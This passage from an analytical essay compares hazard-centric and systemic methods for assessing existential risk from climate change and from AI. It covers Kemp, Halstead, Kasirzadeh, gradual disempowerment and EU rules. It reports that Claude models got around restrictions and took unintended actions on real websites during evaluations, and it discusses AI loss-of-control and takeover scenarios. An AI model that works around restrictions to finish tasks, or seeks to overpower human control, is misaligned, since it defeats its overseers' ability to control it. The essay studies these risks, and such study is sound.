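To explain why modest warming might still end in catastrophe, Kemp and colleagues divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and human responses. They wrote that even if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 5%. Pielke called this a simple mathematical error. He multiplied the five 1% chances together and got 1 in 10 billion.

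Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, if a failure in any one layer is enough to cause it, and 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if all five layers must fail together. Kemp and colleagues had said that disaster could occur in any layer, so their calculation follows from their assumption.

However, the assumption is hard to believe. Very high emissions harm nobody if the climate barely responds, and a fragile society can last a long time if nothing hits it. The first three layers determine how severe the shock is, and the last two determine how well people withstand it. If a catastrophe requires at least one failure in each group, the same 1% figures give a chance of about 1 in 1,700. The layers also affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues point out, and a society in crisis is more likely to respond badly. That would raise the figure, but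 nobody knows by how much. The 1% is invented, and as with the two shocks, the answer depends mostly on how failures combine.

### Whether studying catastrophe is dangerous

Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm. Mistaken predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped persuade several governments to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion, and China's one-child policy led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, and the ban contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

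This argument turns response risk, the systemic side's own concept, against its research programme. Kemp and colleagues answered that understanding extreme risks need not lead to dictatorial policies, and that research on nuclear winter had strengthened the movement for disarmament. Pielke disputed the example, quoting the historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote that the Reagan administration adopted the idea of nuclear winter and presented its arms build-up as the way to prevent one. The examples on both sides show that governments can use a warning for almost any purpose. That gives researchers reason to present their findings carefully, but little reason to avoid the research.

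A related worry was that talk of catastrophe makes people give up. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) wanted communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people to carry out their own research, a scale small enough for trust and large enough for action to matter. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues welcomed this as a complement to their own plan. They found no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism, and noted that one of the papers Bhowmik and colleagues cited found that worry was the best predictor of support for climate policy. The fourth letter, by the legal scholars Ruhl and Craig, proposed an independent scientific agency instead of the IPCC and left room for unpopular measures such as forced relocation. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp and colleagues accepted that the IPCC is slow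 and tends towards the lowest common denominator, but rejected planning without democratic consent.

In *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022), the disaster researcher Kelman objected that *Climate Endgame* cited little from the twentieth century, when his field had already worked out much of its thinking about rare, extreme events. Cremer and Kemp had once made the same complaint about others. Kelman mentioned Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents" and two books, from 1978 and 1983, that debated how far the environment explains disasters. He also thought the paper used the idea of tipping points uncritically, despite evidence against it in ecology. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp and colleagues defended tipping points and said that a short perspective could not catalogue everything. Their better answer was that few of the older works consider extinction. Perrow's theory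 of why nuclear plants fail, for example, may explain how a cascade begins, but it can't show that one would reach everybody.

### From collapse to extinction

In *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), John Halstead, who researched climate change for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, estimated the risk from warming in two parts. The direct part covers harms such as heat and drought, and he could not get its chance of causing extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The most likely direct route to extinction would be a runaway greenhouse effect, which models suggest would need carbon dioxide above at least 3,000 parts per million. The air held about 415 when he wrote, and he thinks burning all recoverable fossil fuel would not raise it to 3,000. The world has also been as much as 17 °C hotter than now without all life dying out.

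Halstead thought such extremes were becoming less likely anyway. Under the policies of 2022, he expected about 2.7 °C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. *Climate Endgame* had cited a model in which low clouds break up, causing roughly 8 °C of additional warming, at CO₂ concentrations the world could approach by 2100. Halstead took this scenario seriously and thought it might kill hundreds of millions of people. But it would require about 1,200 parts per million, and he found it hard to construct a plausible path to that level.

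A systemic assessor would expect most of the danger to be indirect. Halstead concentrated on the risk of war, in which failed harvests might cause civil conflict that spread to neighbouring states and drew in great powers. He found it difficult to see climate change as an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. A war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, seemed more plausible, but even there he thought other causes mattered much more. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was around 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He added that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war also have indirect effects, probably larger ones, so counting such effects would not raise climate change's rank among these risks.

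In the forum discussion of Halstead's report, a critic said that he had ignored cascading risk. Halstead replied that a cascade would change his estimate only if climate change played an important part in the step from collapse to extinction, and he asked for a concrete scenario. The critic described one in which sea walls and other defences fail for lack of money, an engineered pandemic coincides with a drought, the Indian government falls, and someone uses a tactical nuclear weapon. The scenario stopped before extinction, and the critic left readers to continue it.

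Kemp published a complete scenario the following year. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C. After a hurricane strikes New York, NATO starts a solar geoengineering programme, which worsens international tensions. A nuclear war breaks out and ends the programme. The few billion survivors of the nuclear winter then face 4.5 °C of warming within decades, along with new diseases from animals and a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They fail to rebuild industry because they lack accessible fossil fuels, and the last human dies in New Zealand, malnourished and scarred by smallpox.

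This scenario, which Kemp calls speculative, meets the demand for a route to extinction but doesn't show that the route is likely. At least seven things must happen: severe warming, heavy reliance on spraying, nuclear war, a permanent end to the spraying, deadly epidemics among the survivors, a failure to rebuild, and the death of every isolated group. If each had a one in three chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance. At one in ten each, the chance would be 1 in 10 million. The total risk would also include every other sequence that could lead to extinction, but nobody has tried to add them up. Kemp concedes that nobody knows whether ecological crises could end in extinction, and says the same of every other suspected cause.

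Halstead's numbers are also less secure than they look. He says there is essentially no literature on many of the considerations in his model of war, and his best guess is a hundred times smaller than the highest figure he could reach. His treatment of recovery is the weakest part. In the forum discussion he argued that plausible warming would not be a large barrier to rebuilding, because economists put the damage from 4 °C at around 5% of GDP. Those estimates are for a world that still has trade, investment and fertiliser, so they are of little use for predicting how survivors who had lost all three would fare. Halstead accepts in his report that people rebuilding after a catastrophe would face a less hospitable climate.

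Halstead's argument is more convincing on extinction itself. The stable climate in which large farming societies arose covers only about the last 12,000 of humanity's 200,000 years, so small groups of people can evidently survive without it. Large societies may need it, and if warming made their collapse permanent, that would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if millions of people lived on. Neither side has estimated how likely such a collapse is. The systemic case seems strongest for this outcome, but the "extinction risk" that Kemp and colleagues set out to measure doesn't include it.

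## What the dispute changes in assessing risk from AI

AI has the highest estimate in Ord's table, so the choice of method matters more for AI than for any other hazard. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers treated AI as a "seemingly homogenous hazard-cluster", although it might kill people in many ways, some much less direct than others. They also complained that all these scenarios relied on assumptions about a kind of system that nobody had built, and that researchers hardly considered slowing AI development. By their account, Ord recommended research on making advanced AI safe, but not moratoria, citizen surveys or transparency rules. They noted that the same field was often willing to stop dangerous virus research, and suspected that it treated AI differently because researchers wanted the techno-utopian future to which AI is central.

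### The complaints five years on

The first complaint is out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risk into misuse by people, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks that arise as societies come to depend on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates six catastrophic risks and traces a route to harm for each. These divisions are useful because the remedies differ. For example, a company's refusal to serve a would-be terrorist does not correct a model that has learned the wrong goal.

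About half of the second complaint is now out of date. In March 2025 the best models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models could do the same with tasks of up to 27 hours. Models have also begun to misbehave outside thought experiments. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and getting past an obstacle to finish a task falls far short of seizing power. So there is now good evidence for the early steps of the story, but the last steps, in which a system overpowers humanity, are still speculative.

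Later events affect the third complaint in a more complicated way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce the safety commitments that companies now make for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

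The field now considers slowing down, but only in proposals, and OpenAI's post also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to help decide which risks are worth taking, but the best-known plan for limits so far has come from executives of a company that the limits would bind.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

A longer list of AI hazards could still miss how they combine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, one overwhelmingly capable system causes abrupt disaster by pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller harms that reinforce one another and weaken society's resilience, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

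She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. The first four developments below build up at the same time, and the last two follow quickly.

1. AI-made fakes and personalised propaganda pollute public debate until people can no longer argue from shared facts.
2. Criminals take over poorly secured household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
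3. Governments, including democratic ones, monitor their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy splits into two blocs, led by the United States and China, and AI trading makes markets more volatile.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out.
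6. Distrust and disinformation hamper attempts to restore order, while faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the scenario, accumulated damage would matter most in the response to the blackouts, because a society that trusted its officials could ration electricity and repair the grid faster, and might avoid the last step. But the blackouts are a badly chosen trigger. According to Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest shock can make a weakened society collapse, while simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore can't show how much of the harm comes from the years of erosion.

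It also doesn't explain how a collapse might become irreversible. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why nobody would rebuild. Halstead's demand for a concrete route from collapse to extinction applies here as much as it did to warming.

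Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had made a more modest case. Using Ord's idea of a risk factor, they argued that AI systems already in use could make other catastrophes likelier. Rivalry over AI might raise the chance of a nuclear first strike and tempt developers to skimp on safety. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods might undermine vaccination in the next pandemic. AI surveillance might help a repressive government last indefinitely. These routes are plausible, and none needs a superintelligent machine. However, they deliberately left the benefits of AI mostly aside and did not try to work out its net effect on risk. Ord's formula requires the net effect, because a world without AI would also lose whatever help AI gives with vaccines or clean energy.

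Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, doesn't require a shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to listen to people, and people have less power to object. In Chin's version, AI becomes generally capable, businesses adopt it widely, and people lose their jobs, then their means of support and finally their autonomy. Chin points out that this hazard is difficult to prevent because it is a useful product that most people want. A hazard-centric assessor also has little to examine, since no single model need do anything wrong. Most of the remedies would concern how societies adopt AI and how people without paid work get what they need.

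### Why permanence needs its own argument

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, help to sort these scenarios. They distinguish three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause enormous harm does not show that it could bring about any of the three. They divide the total probability into two branches:

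P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if one happens. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, but invented ones show why the division matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10% and Q is 98%. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 0.2%. If gradual disempowerment also has a 1% chance of becoming permanent without any disaster, the total existential risk is 1.2%. Treating every catastrophe as existential would overstate the risk from catastrophes by a factor of fifty, while studying only disasters would miss five-sixths of the total.

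Claims about extinction and claims about disempowerment each need their own evidence. A researcher who argues for extinction has to explain why everyone would die, including scattered groups who depend little on modern infrastructure, while one who argues for disempowerment has to explain why people could never take back the authority they had delegated. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes neither explanation.

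The argument for the decisive route is stronger here because a hostile AI system that was still running could keep preventing survivors from recovering, whereas an asteroid strikes only once. This is a reason for Q to be low, although it assumes a system capable of winning in the first place.

### One cyberattack, assessed both ways

Suppose an attacker uses AI to break into control software that many electricity companies share. Disaster researchers divide risk into four parts, and this case includes all of them.

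| Part of the risk | In this case | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that can find and exploit software flaws, and someone willing to use it | Test models for this ability, check who gets access, and protect them from theft |
| Exposure | The power grids that run the software, and the hospitals, banks and waterworks they supply | Disconnect critical controls from public networks, and use more than one supplier |
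| Vulnerability | Unpatched flaws, few spare parts and no way to run equipment by hand | Fix flaws, store spares and rehearse manual operation |
| Response | Rushed patches, needless shutdowns, or retaliation against the wrong country | Try patches on a few machines first, and set a standard of proof before retaliating |

A hazard-centric assessor would start with the first row and ask how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. The assessor could still consider the other rows. Chin, for example, treats the model's capability as the hazard but also recommends stronger defences and measures to limit damage after an attack.

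The two methods differ more over how the rows affect one another. Chin classes cyber offence as a linear risk whose harm falls mainly on those directly involved. This fits Chin's historical example, Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The classification suits a blackout poorly, because a blackout harms millions of people uninvolved in the attack. If every electricity company runs the same software, one flaw can also expose them all at once, as with the tied ladders.

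A grid could fail even without an attacker. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a power grid in which AI agents trade electricity. The agents might follow one another into the same trades and make the market volatile without any of them malfunctioning. Testing each model separately would not reveal this danger, and an attack could do more damage if the grid were already unstable.

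The last row is easy to overlook. Defending systems in a hurry can cause some of the disruption that the defence is supposed to prevent. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But the Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such patching.

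The systemic assessment is better for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid because it favors measures such as backup controls and spare parts. These help against attackers, storms and faulty software updates, and they still work if someone else releases an equally capable model. Under either assessment, the attack alone does not look existential, because engineers can eventually restore power.

### An adversary that adapts

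The case for resilience is much weaker if the attacker is a system far more capable than people. Unlike a storm, an intelligent adversary looks for the weakest power line. It can also change its plan when a defence works and find weaknesses the defenders never imagined.

Suppose society has 100 possible points of attack, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. An accident that tests one point at random has a 1% chance of hitting a flaw, while an adversary that can examine all 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Halving the chance of a flaw at every point halves the danger from the accident, but only reduces the adversary's chance of success to 39%. To reduce that to 1%, defenders would have to lower the chance of a flaw at each point to about 0.01%.

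Kasirzadeh does not share the field's focus on the decisive route, but explains that its proponents expect such a system to keep winning because each resource it gains makes it better at gaining the next and leaves people less able to interfere. On this view, people should either make the system safe or not build it. Altman and Brockman doubt that even safe goals would be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Chin likewise finds that people who worry about a sudden loss of control concentrate on prevention and spend little time on detailed scenarios of what would follow.

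This is a good reason to put the hazard first, but it depends on a very large gap in ability. With a smaller gap, a system that has to probe 100 defences may trip an alarm on the third. It also needs access to tools, money and machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can excel at mathematics or programming and still have little influence beyond the setting where people use it. Better defences and tighter permissions can prevent a great deal of harm from today's models and from people who misuse them. They would also give people more time to respond if a more dangerous system appeared, although nobody knows how much.

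Proponents of systemic assessment can accept the argument about adversaries and still ask why anyone would build such a system. Competition is part of the answer. Grey and Segerie describe how it puts developers under pressure to release systems before testing them adequately. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerously unsafe system, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. Each company may be taking that risk mainly because its rivals are making progress, and an assessor who examined the companies one at a time would learn little about that reason.

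Reducing the number of companies would lower the chance of at least one unsafe release, but the remaining companies would hold more power. OpenAI defends competition partly by arguing that it helps prevent such concentration. Competition and concentrated power can therefore both produce the hazard, and reducing one may worsen the other. Rules that bind every developer avoid this trade-off better than a monopoly does. If such rules cut each company's chance of an unsafe release from 20% to 2%, the chance of at least one would fall to about 10%.

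The two answers are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If defences can't contain a superintelligent system, the risk depends almost entirely on whether companies and governments decide to build one, and their rivalries and incentives shape that decision. But understanding those pressures does not stop them from racing to build it. Cremer and Kemp doubted that technological progress is unstoppable, and the proposed limits will test that view much more severely than the ban on weather warfare did.

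### What companies and regulators assess

Most assessments of advanced AI consider one hazard at a time. Chin reports that leading developers, under their safety frameworks, generally test models for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

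The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar list but calls its four entries "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain how far this departs from the usual meaning. In finance, a systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

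A risk can be systemic in one sense and not the other. If most banks used the same outdated model to approve loans, and it made the same mistake at each, a financial regulator could reasonably call that a systemic risk. It probably would not count as one under the Act, because on the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse. The risk from a frontier model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon could count, even if the harm involved no chain of failing institutions.

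The code leaves some room for a broader assessment. Under it, compounding effects are one sign of a systemic risk, and companies should consider dangers to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues doubt that these provisions will matter much compared with the four named risks.

A systemic assessment would add questions that can't be answered by testing a model. Hacker and colleagues suggest looking at four levels: a single model on which many services depend, several models that fail in the same way, models built into large online platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts and banks. Assessors would also have to ask whether those services could run without AI and how long they would take to recover. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems.

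This would be difficult. A developer can test its own model, but it may not know everywhere its customers have installed it, and it knows even less about its rivals' customers. Regulators would have to collect that information, much of it commercially sensitive, and companies already complain of overlapping rules. The science is also immature. Darius and colleagues say research on systemic risks from interacting AI has only just begun, and Hacker and colleagues cite a warning that experts from different disciplines may model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways.

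Deciding what to do with the results may be even harder. A company can promise not to release a model that passes a certain test of cyberattack skill, but nobody has proposed a comparable threshold for the fragility of a society. If ten companies each contributed a little to that fragility, it would be unclear which should stop.
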